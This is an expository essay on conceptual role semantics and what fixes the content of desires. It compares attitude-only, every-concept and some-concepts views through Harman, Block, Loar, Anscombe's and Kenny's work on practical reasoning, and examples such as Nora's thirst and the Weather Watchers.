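# Conceptual role semantics for desires and goals

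## What conceptual role semantics says, and how a desire differs from a belief

Conceptual role semantics is the theory that a thought's content, or what it is about, comes from the role its concepts play in perception, reasoning and action. A parallel theory in the philosophy of language concerns the meanings of words, and both owe much to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use. Wilfrid Sellars usually gets credit for the first systematic version, in the 1950s. Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, traces the idea back to Rudolf Carnap in 1934 and reads Sellars's first paper on it as largely a response to Carnap.

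Most of that work concerned beliefs, but the desires of people and animals have content too. What makes a desire a desire for one thing rather than another? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. Four things could count as her getting it: she might possess a cup soon without drinking it, possess one someday, drink one soon, or drink one someday. Philosophers call the state of affairs that would fulfill a desire its satisfaction condition, and Nora's is most likely that she drinks a cup soon. But she might put the kettle on no matter which of the four she wanted, so this action alone is not enough to determine which one she wants, if there is a fact about that.

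### Harman's four claims

In *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics* (1987), Gilbert Harman builds the theory from four claims. Words get their meanings from the concepts and thoughts that people can use them to express. Thoughts get their contents from the concepts that make them up. Concepts get their contents from their "functional role" in a person's psychology, meaning what they do in perception and in reasoning, including the practical reasoning that leads to action. Finally, that role includes relations to things in the world, including past and future things. This fourth claim makes the theory "nonsolipsistic", since a solipsistic theory would treat the role as entirely inside the head.

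Harman counts hopes, fears and desires as thoughts, along with beliefs, so his theory covers desires too, at least in principle. The roles belong to concepts rather than to whole attitudes, most of which a person has once or never. The relevant use of concepts is in working something out, such as adding a column of figures, rather than in telling someone else the total.

"And" is the standard example, because its rules are so short. Suppose a thinker has some mental symbol C that joins two thoughts, P and Q, into a third, C(P, Q). What would make C the concept "and"? Harman's answer is a pair of rules that logicians already had:

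- Introduction: from P and Q, infer C(P, Q).
- Elimination: from C(P, Q), infer P, and likewise infer Q.

If C is the concept "and", someone who accepts that it is raining and that it is cold, and who considers whether C(it is raining, it is cold), will have a strong tendency to accept it unless they give up one of the first two beliefs. Someone who starts by accepting C(it is raining, it is cold) will have the same tendency to accept each half. These are constitutive inferences, meaning that a thinker must be disposed to make them in order to have the concept. The concept "or" supports only the first kind of inference, since anyone who accepts both P and Q will also accept "P or Q", but nobody infers "it is raining" directly from "it is raining or it is cold". Harman adds that these are only tendencies, which other factors can override, and that the account depends on the assumption that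 reasoning alone fixes the logical concepts.

Most concepts are less tidy. The concept "green" depends largely on perception, but also on reasoning. For example, green is a sign of unripeness in some fruits, and what is green at a given place and time is not also red there. "Because" seems to depend mainly on inference to the best explanation, with perception adding little or nothing.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives two arguments, both relevant to desires, that a concept's meaning depends on its role in thinking rather than on a simpler link between a symbol and a thing. First, a device could respond to red things without fail and still grasp the concept "red" no better than a thermostat grasps heat. A thinker must also know that red things are colored and are not blue. Second, a person who knows both names can accept that table salt dissolves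 while doubting that sodium chloride does, although they are the same substance. The difference must lie in how the two concepts figure in the person's thinking. This second argument readily applies to desires, since a cook can want table salt on the eggs and be averse to sodium chloride.

### Which connections count

Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, defines the conceptual role of a representation as the part it plays when an agent perceives, thinks and makes decisions. The role includes both what a thought causes and what it would have caused in other circumstances. It leaves out causes and effects that have nothing to do with meaning, such as any benefit happy thoughts may have for the immune system.

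Theorists disagree over which of these many connections fix content. If all of them do, people who differ in their beliefs also differ in their concepts, and it is hard to see how two people could disagree about the same thing. The same problem arises for desires. Suppose Nora makes her tea in a pot and her neighbor uses a bag. If every step from wanting to doing fixed content, they could not want the same drink. One common solution is to let only a few connections fix content, as with the two rules for "and", and to treat the rest as things the thinker happens to believe or do.

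Theorists also disagree over what a conceptual role includes. On the narrow, or "short-armed", version, it includes only the steps from one thought to another. The wide, or "long-armed", version adds the steps from perception to thought and from thought to action, which Sellars called language-entry and language-departure moves. The usual argument for including things outside the head is Hilary Putnam's imaginary Twin Earth, where a different chemical looks and behaves just like water. A person there could make all the same inferences as a person here and still be thinking about that other chemical.

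A philosopher can put off choosing between a narrow and a wide theory for a long time when explaining beliefs, but desires raise the question at once. The most distinctive feature of wanting seems to be its motivational role, the part of a state's role that links it to choosing, planning, acting and being rewarded. A strictly narrow theory can include the step from a belief and a desire to an intention, if it counts that step as an inference, but it can't include the action itself. Only a wide theory lets what an agent does about a desire help determine what the desire is for.

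Philosophers also disagree about what sort of fact a role is. On the causal reading, a concept's role consists in the transitions a thinker does make, or would make in the right circumstances. On the normative reading, it consists in the transitions a thinker ought to make, or is permitted to make. Chrisman (2017), in *Conceptual Role Accounts of Meaning in Metaethics*, lists this first among the choices any complete account must make.

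People turn to the normative reading to explain mistakes. Block uses an example from Saul Kripke. One person means addition by "+" and, through a slip, answers "5" to the sum 57 + 65. Another person means by "+" a function that matches addition everywhere except at 57 and 65, where it gives 5, so this person's answer is correct. Since both give the same answer, a causal theorist has to find the difference in their other dispositions, such as a readiness to correct the answer later, and skeptics ask why those could not be the same too. A normative theorist can say that the first person broke a rule and the second did not, but then has to explain where the rule comes from.

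A smoker who wants to be healthy and goes on smoking raises the same difficulty for desire. If the role consists in what the smoker tends to do, each cigarette is some evidence that the desire is weak or is for something other than health. The desire can be for health without qualification if the role instead consists in what the smoker ought to do given the desire, and the smoker is then failing to act on it. The causal reading is practical because an experimenter can measure tendencies, but it has more trouble distinguishing a failure to pursue one goal from the successful pursuit of another.

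### Attitude, content and direction of fit

A psychological state such as a belief or desire has two components, an attitude and a content. The attitude is the way the person holds the content, such as believing, wanting or fearing it. If one person believes that the pandemic is over and another wants it to be over, their states have the same content. That content gives the condition under which the belief is true and, as Chalmers notes, the condition that would satisfy the desire.

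Block distinguishes two claims about a state's role. The weaker claim is that its role makes a state a belief rather than a desire, which doesn't explain why the belief is that snow melts rather than that grass grows. The stronger claim, which is conceptual role semantics proper, is that the state's specific content depends on its role too. Motivational role could therefore matter in either of two ways. It might only make a state a desire, with the content coming from concepts that got their content in perception and belief. Or it might also help determine what the agent wants.

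Desires are usually distinguished from beliefs by their direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe introduced the idea in *Intention* (1957) with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might be identical. But if the man's list doesn't match what he buys, the mistake is in what he did, whereas if the detective's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the list. Desires are like the shopping list because people act to make the world match them, and beliefs are like the detective's list because people revise them to match the world.

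In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor of direction of fit with a statement about dispositions. A belief that p, where p is any state of affairs, tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not p. A desire that p tends to endure despite that perception and to dispose the person to bring p about. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge stops believing it when they see an empty shelf, while someone who wants there to be milk goes on wanting it and, other things equal, heads for the shop. Hopes and wishes have the same direction of fit as desires, and according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Smith was content to call them all "pro-attitudes".

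Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, object to this test's use of a perception that not p. If having that perception already involves believing that not p, then Smith has used belief to explain belief. If the perception is only an appearance, the test gives wrong answers. For example, an experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Sobel and Copp also give a counterexample to the desire half of the test. Sue, a fair-weather football fan, wants the 49ers to win but loses that desire once she sees them losing. Her desire behaves like a belief by Smith's test, even though it is a real desire while it lasts.

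One reply distinguishes desires from beliefs by their norms rather than by what the states do. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, holds that a state is a desire that p if, when p is not the case, the state gives its owner a subjective reason to make it the case (quoted in Paar 2025, *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*). On this account it doesn't matter how long the state survives, so Sue's case is no longer a problem. Sobel and Copp had already objected to an earlier account of this kind, arguing that a state has its norms because it is a desire, so the norms cannot be what makes it one.

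The other reply, which is more modest and which Sobel and Copp themselves leave room for, is to drop the single test and distinguish the two attitudes by a cluster of roles. For a desire that p, candidates from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include acting in ways one believes will bring p about, taking pleasure in its seeming that p, and attending to reasons in favor of p. Sue can show enough of these to count as wanting a win, even if only briefly. There is no consensus on this, but the cluster seems the better approach for anyone hoping to find desires in animals or machines, if only because it gives them several kinds of evidence to look for. It also keeps what was right in Smith's version, since desires still typically persist and move the agent to act, even if neither feature defines them.

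None of this explains how a state gets its content, since Smith's test starts from a state that is already about p and sorts it into belief or desire. The test can't simply be reversed so that a desire is for whatever it moves the agent to bring about, because a woman who stutters has a disposition to act so as to stutter but does not want to. A better version ties the desire to whatever actions the agent believes are likely to bring p about, but it requires the agent's beliefs to have content already. It also wrongly counts Dennis Stampe's nervous tennis player as wanting to double-fault, because the player's belief that serving a certain way will cause a double fault makes the player serve that way.

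*Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism* (Bromwich 2009) gives a harder case, the belief that adultery is wrong. Someone with this belief would give it up if they had a decisive reason to think it false, as they should with a belief. But the belief moves them to be faithful and to condemn adulterers, and neither of those is the state of affairs that adultery is wrong. Smith thinks it implausible that any belief moves people in this way on its own. But if Bromwich is right that some do, what a state moves an agent to do can differ from what the state is about.

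Conversely, a desire can have content without moving anyone to act. Someone can apparently want pi to be a rational number, or want never to have been born. No action would help satisfy either desire, so their effects on action can hardly distinguish them. The natural explanation is that they contain different concepts. A defender of the action-based account can call these wishes rather than true desires. That protects the account of wanting, but wishes also have content, which still needs to be explained.

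### Why belief came first

Philosophers mostly modeled conceptual role semantics on how one belief leads to another. Chalmers observes that people often take "inference" to cover only transitions between judgments or beliefs, though he also includes the transition from belief and desire to intention. Harman includes practical reasoning in the definition of functional role, and says that it ends in a change of plans or intentions, whereas theoretical reasoning ends in a change of beliefs. But his examples are "and", "not", "because", colors, shapes and numbers, and none of them really depends on action.

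Logic is probably part of the reason conceptual role semantics has focused more on belief than on desire. Harman warns that logic is a theory of implication, not of reasoning, but it gave philosophers exact rules to use as examples of constitutive inferences. The step from wanting something to acting on that desire has no rules that are as short or as widely accepted. Philosophers also had a respectable reason not to look for any. If concepts have the same content in every thought, a theory that explains their content in beliefs also explains it in desires, and an account of motivation only has to add the wanting.

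The first question is whether motivational role helps determine what is wanted. Suppose that a state's links to perception and belief stay the same, but what it moves the agent to do changes. If motivational role contributes to content, this change can alter what the agent wants. Otherwise, it can affect only how strongly the agent wants the thing, or whether the agent wants it at all. Work on practical reasoning and thirst, as well as experiments with rats, bears on this question.

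The second question is whether anyone can find such a role in a trained agent, such as an artificial neural network that has learned to find its way through a maze. Training adjusts the network's internal connections until its behavior scores well, and nobody writes a goal into it by hand. If the network still ends up with a goal, some part of its internal activity should play the role of a desire. That part should combine with information about the surroundings to produce actions, and changing it should change where the network goes. Researchers can test this far more directly in a network than in a person, because they can record all of the network's internal activity and change any part of it. Success would show that a state moves the agent, but researchers would still need an answer to the first question to say what the state is a desire for.

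## Wanting water and believing there is water

Suppose Nora wants water and believes that there is water in a glass on the table. Her desire and her belief are different attitudes, but together they give her a reason to pick up the glass only because the concept "water" occurs in both. If she wanted lemonade instead, the same belief would give her no reason to pick it up.

When Nora sees or feels water in a glass, she comes to believe it contains water, and she infers from this belief that the glass will be heavy and that its contents would put out a match. When she wants water, she drinks some. Her drinking might help make her concept a concept of water, or it might only show that she wants whatever the concept already stood for.

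### Why roles belong to concepts

Harman argues that concepts have roles that could give them content, but that most whole attitudes do not. He starts from Gilbert Ryle's remark that people use the same words over and over but use most sentences once or never. A sentence therefore can't get its meaning from its own pattern of use, and must get it from its words and how they fit together. Harman thinks the same is true of thoughts. His example is the belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola. Hardly anyone has held this belief, and it is hard to think what use it would have, but its content is clear.

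The desire to bathe in Coca-Cola is also rare, but it is clear what it is a desire for. Nora's desire for water seems different, since it comes back several times a day and usually leads her to drink. Some philosophers start from thirst and identify what a creature wants with what satisfies it. But we can't work out the content of every desire from its usual effects, because the desire to bathe in Coca-Cola has none.

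Even a rare desire seems to have a conditional role, which is what it would cause if someone had it. A person who wanted to bathe in Coca-Cola would tend to do whatever they believed would fill the tub. This is only a weak objection to Harman, because nobody learns the conditional role separately. It follows from how people act on desires in general and what they can do with the concepts "bathe" and "Coca-Cola".

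Brian Loar raised a different doubt, about whether thoughts literally contain concepts as parts. Two beliefs might have something in common without sharing a component. Harman compares the question to asking whether a number's prime factors are parts of it. It is useful to know that twelve and fifteen share the factor three, whether or not three is a part of either number. Similarly, Nora's belief and desire can share the concept "water" whether or not it is literally a part of them.

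### What motivational role might add

If content comes from concepts, drinking can affect what Nora wants only by affecting one of the concepts in her desire. Philosophers can then give three answers about motivational role:

- On the attitude-only answer, it settles only that a state is a desire. "Water" gets its content in perception and belief and keeps that content when it turns up in a desire.
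- On the every-concept answer, it is part of the role of every concept. What people do because of thoughts about water helps make "water" the concept it is.
- On the some-concepts answer, it is part of the role of certain concepts, perhaps "danger", and not of others, perhaps "water".

The attitude-only answer is popular well beyond conceptual role semantics. In *Mental content and functional role*, Schwarz attributes it to Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske and Barry Loewer. Philosophers often picture it as a pair of boxes in the head. Nora believes that she is drinking water if a mental sentence meaning "I drink water" is in her belief box, and she wants to drink water if the same sentence is in her desire box. The mind uses the contents of the two boxes differently, but the sentence means the same in both.

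Among conceptual role theorists, Hartry Field comes closest to this. In *Mental Representation* (1978), he separates the question of what relation a person must have to an inner sentence to believe it from the question of what gives the sentence its meaning. His 1977 definition of conceptual role uses only probabilities. According to Block's *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986), two sentences A and B have the same role for a person if P(A|C) = P(B|C) for every other sentence C, where P(A|C) is how probable the person considers A given C. Reference to things in the world is a separate factor.

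How much Nora wants something doesn't affect these roles. Suppose she assigns a probability of 0.9 to the glass containing water and 0.1 to it containing vinegar. If she is thirsty, and drinking water is worth 10 to her and drinking vinegar –20, the expected value of drinking is 0.9 × 10 – 0.1 × 20 = 7, so she drinks. If she isn't thirsty and water is worth only 1, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 – 0.1 × 20 = –1.1, so she doesn't drink. Her probabilities are the same in both cases, so by Field's definition every sentence has the same role, even though her behavior differs. Since Field was defining meaning and not discussing desire, it is safer to call this a consequence of his definition than a view he argued for.

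Block is the best candidate for the every-concept answer, because decision making is part of what he means by a conceptual role. A word's role is whatever it contributes to the roles of sentences, and "water" affects Nora's decisions. But for Block, a conceptual role extends only as far as the skin, so it includes the movement of her arm but not the water in the glass.

Harman is harder to place, but his view is a generous version of the some-concepts answer. He holds that in the most elementary cases, having a concept of something involves both perceiving it and acting appropriately toward it. An animal perceives something as food if it treats it as food, for example by eating it, and he means real food in the outside world. But he also thinks that reasoning alone may fix the meaning of "and", and that a concept like "quark" may get its content entirely from inference. So although action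 is basic to his theory, he doesn't require every concept to have its own link to action.

The concept "I" may be the clearest case for that answer. Block points out that if he believed "I am in danger of being run over", he would jump aside, but he might not if he thought he was Napoleon and believed "Ned Block is in danger of being run over". Both beliefs are about the same man, but they differ in how directly they affect what he does. Nora's desire presumably contains "I" too, since she wants to drink the water herself. Sinclair's *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts* defends a similar treatment of moral concepts, in which their roles include links to desire-like states. Evaluative concepts such as "better" and "ought" are the usual examples of concepts with such links.

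### Loar's joint definition of belief and desire

All three answers assume that we can say what a desire does. According to the usual formula, as given in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone who desires that P and believes that doing Q will bring about P will, all else equal, do Q. This explains desire in terms of belief. But explaining belief in terms of action would require desire, because Nora's belief about the glass doesn't lead her to act unless she wants something.

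In *Mind and Meaning*, Loar (1981) avoids the circle by defining both attitudes at once, through their places in a single psychological theory. The technique comes from Frank Ramsey, and David Lewis had already applied it to the mind. In outline, it has three steps.

1. Write the theory as one long statement. It might include these clauses: people looking at a glass of water in good light tend to believe that there is water in front of them; people who believe that P and Q tend to believe that P; and people who desire that P and believe that doing Q will bring about P tend to do Q.
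2. Replace "believe" with X and "desire" with Y wherever they occur.
3. Define believing as whatever relation fills the place of X, and desiring as whatever relation fills the place of Y, in the pair that makes the whole statement true or nearly true.

The definition works like a pair of simultaneous equations. Neither x + y = 10 nor x − y = 2 alone determines x, but together they give x = 6 and y = 4. Similarly, no single clause picks out belief or desire, but the whole theory might pick out both, because its other words describe only perception, movement and logical structure.

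The method separates beliefs from desires and also distinguishes states of each kind by their content. The clauses contain P and Q, so each content has its own place in the theory. Seeing water produces a different belief from seeing sand, and the two beliefs combine with different desires to produce action. "That I drink water" can therefore label a particular place, much as "40 degrees" labels a particular temperature. Nora's desire has its place partly because of what it would make her do given various beliefs.

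For this reason I would not say that Loar fully accepts the attitude-only answer, although Pearce (2016), in *A Pure Representationalist Account of Belief and Desire*, cites him for the claim that functional role makes a state a belief or a desire. He doesn't give the every-concept answer either, since his definitions apply to whole attitudes. Block groups him with Field as someone who adds a second factor to account for the link between inner states and the world. On that reading, motivational role would help fix the inner part of what Nora wants, while something else would determine which liquid she wants.

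### Two creatures with the same beliefs about water

Ash and Bo are imaginary creatures that draw the same inferences about water. Each forms an inner symbol, W, when it sees water, and infers from W that the stuff is wet, runs downhill and puts out fires. Each also has a state containing W that it reports by saying "I want water". When Ash is in this state, it finds water and drinks it, but Bo does something different.

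If Bo does whatever it believes will keep it away from water, the natural description is that Bo dislikes water and uses the word "want" oddly. W still stands for water, because Bo avoids water by using true beliefs about where the water is. Bo's behavior is evidence of its attitude and gives us no reason to change the content, as the attitude-only answer predicts.

If Bo goes to the water and washes in it, both creatures want water, but they want to do different things with it, and the difference lies in the concepts "drink" and "wash". Bo could intend the same thing as Ash and end up washing once, as a slip. But Bo also has beliefs about its own actions, and after a few surprises it would learn to expect washing. It would then no longer draw the same inferences as Ash, which makes the original description of the two creatures hard to maintain.

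In the hardest version, Bo heads for sand when it "wants water", settles down contentedly on arrival, and never believed that the sand would get it any water. A defender of the every-concept answer has some reason to say that W partly means sand, but W also occurs in Bo's beliefs, and nobody would say that Bo looks at a full glass of water and believes, even partly, that there is sand in it. It seems no better to say that Bo wants water and is bad at getting it, since nothing it does is an attempt to get water.

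Schwarz argues against the attitude-only answer with a similar case, in which a state has the content that horses can fly but causes whatever behavior the subject believes will get them coffee. The state isn't a desire, belief or hope that horses can fly, because it does none of the things those states do, and it isn't a desire for coffee, because it has the wrong content. Schwarz concludes that no such state is possible, and that role must therefore constrain content as well as attitude. If content came entirely from something other than role, such as causal links between symbols and objects, it would be a mystery why a desire about coffee should lead to coffee.

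A defender of the boxes can explain most of this. Nora's desire box contains W, and her belief box contains "if I lift the glass and drink, I get W". The two combine because they contain the same symbol, and they would combine whatever it stood for. If W stands for water and her belief is true, she gets water. Bo's sand-seeking state doesn't combine with Bo's beliefs in this way, so it isn't a desire containing W in the relevant sense, whatever Bo calls it.

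But this explanation doesn't cover the last step, where the symbol for lifting has to make Nora lift something. If it always made her sneeze instead, it would be a strange concept of lifting, even if her inferences about lifting were sensible. So I think the some-concepts answer is best. Concepts of things an agent can do directly seem to get part of their content from their motivational role, while "water" can get its content from perception and belief and influence action through them.

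Two people can also behave identically while their thoughts differ in content. Block imagines that he and his double on Putnam's Twin Earth both find their pants on fire beside a swimming pool. Both think "water, thank God, puts out fires" and jump in, but only one of them is thinking about water. He then imagines a tour bus carrying travelers from both planets. The Earthlings prefer drinking water to gasoline. The Twin Earthlings have no preferences about water because they have never thought about it, yet the two groups need not differ in their genes or in the sensory stimulation they have received. Block takes this as a reason for psychologists to recognize a kind of content that the two groups share.

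Robert Stalnaker drew a stronger conclusion from a similar case. Mary plays the cello at three in the morning to annoy her neighbor Fred, and her double behaves the same way to annoy Twin Fred. Stalnaker inferred that Mary's behavioral dispositions entail nothing about the content of her attitudes. Schwarz replies that her dispositions don't settle which Fred she has in mind but still rule out most hypotheses about her attitudes. Nobody could make sense of Mary's cello playing by attributing to her the beliefs and desires of a randomly chosen person.

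### Desires that move nobody

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures that are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, beliefs and desires, but their bodies are incapable of any behavior. One of them might want it to rain all afternoon, but it could not have that desire if wanting were a disposition to act.

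The obvious defense is that a being that cannot act would act if it could. Strawson replies that the conditions that trigger a disposition may not include turning a thing into an agent. *Whimsical Desires* (Milligan 2007) endorses this limit. Without it, almost anything would have almost any disposition. Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*, but a pile of the chemicals in a human body is not, even though it would applaud if someone arranged it into the right sort of person.

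Human cases are less clear, because people are already agents. Someone in mourning wants a dead friend back and knows that nothing will help. A defender of dispositions can reply, without breaking Strawson's rule, that the mourner would act on any real hope. Milligan thinks the rule needs tightening, and offers a case in which wanting has even less to do with acting. A man's best friend has published a theory that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is H2O. The man hopes his friend is right and, once he understands the paper, also wants Torter to be H2O, purely for his friend's sake. He can do nothing about it and may feel no frustration.

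Harman's point about concepts easily explains the content of this desire. The man knows what H2O is from chemistry and what Torter is from the paper, and he can combine the two concepts in a desire as well as in a belief. Similarly, a Weather Watcher gets its concept of rain from seeing and predicting rain. This is a problem for a strict every-concept answer, because "rain" has no links to behavior in a Weather Watcher. A defender of that answer could deny that Weather Watchers have our concept of rain, but that would be hard to accept if Weather Watchers agreed with us about every shower.

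The Weather Watchers may be a bigger problem for the attitude-only answer, even though it explains the contents of their states more easily. On that answer, a state is a desire because of its motivational role, and the Weather Watchers have no states that move them to act on the outside world. Strawson himself suggests that wanting is more closely connected with pleasure and displeasure than with action. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that the example refutes the view that wanting is a disposition to act, but finds little argument for the suggestion about pleasure. If a looser cluster of roles defined desire, a Weather Watcher could count as wanting rain if it dwelt on the signs of rain and was disappointed by a clear sky.

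Harman would probably object to the story itself. He says that we come to attribute beliefs and desires to a creature only because it can detect features of its surroundings and attain what we take to be its goals. We couldn't discover a Weather Watcher's desires in that way, but it doesn't follow that it has none. Harman also claims that no one has explained what desires are without appealing to relations to the external world. That claim is compatible with a creature having desires even if perception is its only relation to the world.

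### Attitudes that differ only in content

All of this assumes that Nora could believe and want the same thing, which Pearce denies. He thinks a desire differs from a belief only in what it represents, and that desires represent things as rewarding. Nora's belief represents water as being in the glass, while her desire represents drinking it as rewarding. Mendelovici, in *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, accepts a similar view, on which even the "believing" part of a belief is a content that the person represents.

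Pearce argues partly from self-knowledge. Nora can usually tell that she wants water by attending to the water and how appealing it is. If what a state tends to cause made it a desire, it would be puzzling how she could know what she wants so easily, without first watching what she does. Pearce proposes that she is attending to what her brain represents as rewarding. He identifies desires with the reward representations that neuroscientists use to explain goal-directed learning.

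Such a view must not treat wanting as an ordinary belief that something is good. Lewis proved in *Desire as Belief* (1988) that a simple version of that idea conflicts with standard decision theory. Let A be the proposition that Nora drinks the water, and G the proposition that it would be good for her to drink it. Suppose that the strength of her desire for A always equals the probability she gives to G. In the decision theory Lewis uses, the value of A is calculated on the assumption that A is true, so learning A can't change that value. Learning A therefore can't change the probability of G either, so P(G|A) = P(G).

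This equation can hold at one moment and fail when Nora learns something new. Suppose that P(A) = 0.5, P(G) = 0.6 and the two are independent, so that P(A and G) = 0.3 and P(A or G) = 0.8. She then learns only that at least one is true. P(G) rises to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, while P(G|A) stays at 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so her desire can no longer match her belief as the theory requires. Someone who holds Pearce's view can avoid this problem by denying that the strength of a desire is a probability, since representing water as rewarding need not be the same as believing that it is.

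This still doesn't explain how Nora's wanting water differs from her calmly believing that water would be rewarding, which she might do without being thirsty. The two must differ further in content, but it isn't obvious how. We also need to explain what makes a state in her brain represent reward rather than, say, temperature. A conceptual role theorist would probably point to the state's effects on choice and learning. Motivational role would then be part of the concept "rewarding", so the some-concepts answer would apply to at least that concept. Pearce could accept this, being neutral on where contents come from, but Mendelovici thinks that the most basic contents come from conscious experience and so could not.

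## Reasoning that ends in opening an umbrella

Loar's joint definition of belief and desire makes the step from wanting to acting sound like a disposition, such as salt's tendency to dissolve. But people also reason their way to actions, and some of that reasoning might be constitutive of wanting, as the two rules for "and" are constitutive of that concept. If so, conceptual role semantics could treat wanting much as it treats logical concepts.

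Someone caught in the rain might think, "Only opening my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open my umbrella." This is a practical inference, one that ends in an intention or an action instead of a belief. The example comes from Brandom's *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning* (1998), where "shall" expresses an intention and "will" only a prediction. The inference mentions no desire, and philosophers disagree about whether it needs to.

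### Anscombe on wanting a cow

In *Intention*, Anscombe thought practical reasoning ended in an action, such as going to the market. She complained that philosophers treated it as ordinary reasoning about practical subjects, ending in a belief such as "I ought to go to the market". In her example, a farmer reasons that there are good Jersey cows in the Hereford market, and goes. She rejected adding "I want a Jersey cow" as a first premise. The farmer has to want one for the reasoning to make sense, but the want sets the goal and isn't a premise.

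Small (2022), in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, explains why adding the want as a premise wouldn't help. The fact that Hereford has good Jerseys could lead one person to go there and another, who hopes to ruin the farm, to stay away. The fact that someone wants a Jersey could also lead to different actions, depending on their goals. Anscombe later used Anselm Müller's example of someone who consults a psychiatrist because they want to kill their parents. This person reasons from a fact about what they want, but the desire they act on is to be rid of the trouble.

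Anscombe didn't think that people usually recite such reasoning to themselves. It describes an order already present in what they do. A man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill a cistern with poisoned water, and fills the cistern to poison the people in the house. If we keep asking him why, his answers go from the arm to the poisoning. *Intention* (Thompson 1998), an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe's book, points out that the man's reasoning about how to do it goes the other way, from the poisoning to the arm.

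Another of Anscombe's examples is a man who believes that Vitamin X is good for men over 60, that pigs' tripes are full of it, and that he is over 60. He sees tripes and takes some. His premises don't prove that he will eat the tripes or that he has to. He might be a vegetarian or already full, and a vitamin pill might have done just as well. Anscombe insisted that he was reasoning anyway, which raises the question of what makes such reasoning good.

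### Kenny's logic of satisfactoriness

In 1966, Anthony Kenny proposed that practical reasoning has its own logic. The rules of ordinary logic never lead from truths to a falsehood. Kenny wanted rules that would never lead from a plan that satisfies an agent's goals to a plan that doesn't, and he called the property they preserve "satisfactoriness". They apply to "fiats", which state how things are to be rather than how they are. If p is a statement, p! is the fiat with the same content. Small gives the basic rule, which is the mirror image of ordinary logic:

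- If q follows from p in ordinary logic, then p! follows from q! in the logic of satisfactoriness.
- If q follows from p together with some beliefs, then p! follows from q! together with the same beliefs.

"I hug Fred" implies "I hug someone", so a person whose goal is to hug someone can conclude that they are to hug Fred. Similarly, suppose Nora's goal is to stay dry and she believes that she will stay dry if she opens her umbrella. "I open my umbrella", together with this belief, implies "I stay dry", so she can conclude that she is to open it. She could equally well conclude that she is to stand under an awning, if she believes that would work.

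In ordinary deductive logic, adding premises never invalidates an inference, but in Kenny's logic, adding a goal can. If Nora also wants to keep both hands free, opening the umbrella no longer satisfies all her goals, so she can't infer that she is to open it. She can still infer that she is to stand under the awning. Adding a belief can't invalidate an inference, because whatever implied her goals before still implies them.

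Aune, in *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning*, holds that ordinary logic is enough. He argues that reasoning to a sufficient means commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like inferring that it has rained from the fact that the streets are wet and that rain makes them wet. Someone could get money by robbing a miserly uncle, but it doesn't follow that they should decide to rob him. Aune thinks that people don't usually deduce their choices, and that we should judge those choices using theories of probability and preference. The uncle example doesn't refute Kenny, because most people have other goals that robbing an uncle would frustrate, and in Kenny's logic those goals block the conclusion. Kenny also claims only that an agent may draw such conclusions, not that they must.

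Anscombe's objections are harder to answer. "I stay dry and I hum a tune" implies "I stay dry", so Kenny's rules let Nora conclude from her goal of staying dry that she is to stay dry and hum a tune. The rules also exclude steps that are necessary but not sufficient, such as starting the engine in order to drive to work. Small has a good reply about the engine: a necessary step is worth taking only as part of a sufficient plan, or when the agent can reasonably expect to find the rest of the plan later. If the garage door won't open, there is no point in starting the car. But Small agrees with Anscombe about the humming, because a means has to help bring about the goal and humming doesn't help Nora stay dry.

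This restriction to means helps us work out what someone wants. Nora may know that opening her umbrella will block the view of the person behind her, but if it didn't, she wouldn't look for another way to block it. If every foreseen effect of her actions counted as a goal, she would have far too many goals.

By 1974, Anscombe had concluded that practical reasoning didn't need a separate logic. Suppose plants absorb certain substances if the soil contains them, and grow spectacularly if they absorb them. A scientist who finds the substances in the soil can predict spectacular growth. A gardener who wants spectacular growth can use the same two facts in the opposite order and put the substances in the soil. Small compares this to a single road that people can travel in either direction.

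If Anscombe was right, the scientist's prediction and the gardener's aim have the same content and differ only in how they are used, as the attitude-only answer implies. Small thinks the gardener's premises also differ from the scientist's, because the gardener thinks of feeding the plants as a way of making them grow, and "a way of" is a concept that belongs to practical thinking. But even if Small is right about "a way of", that gives us no reason to think "growth" means something different to the gardener.

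Aune's position is closer still to the attitude-only answer. An intention is realized exactly when the matching prediction is true, so Aune thinks logic doesn't need to distinguish them. He supports this partly with what Wilfrid Sellars called the "So Be It" principle, which says it is reasonable to accept whatever one takes to be inevitable. But someone who is resigned to getting wet doesn't try to get wet. Even if Aune is right about logic, a theory of goals has to distinguish expecting or accepting something from looking for ways to bring it about.

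### From a thought to a movement

These rules don't explain how someone gets from reasoning to opening the umbrella, because on Kenny's account the conclusion is still a thought. Sellars fills this gap with language-departure moves, in which a person responds to a thought with a movement. Perception works in the opposite direction. Someone who sees a ball and thinks "this is red" has learned to respond to red things in this way. They haven't inferred the thought from another thought, and the ball isn't a premise. Similarly, someone who thinks "I shall raise my hand now" has a reliable tendency to raise it, but raising it isn't a conclusion.

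Sellars called such thoughts volitions, and described them as "prior intentions whose time has come". Anscombe instead took the action itself to be the conclusion of the reasoning. Sellars's view is closer to Harman's, that practical reasoning ends in a change of intentions, and to that of Michael Bratman, who mainly studies reasoning from one intention to another.

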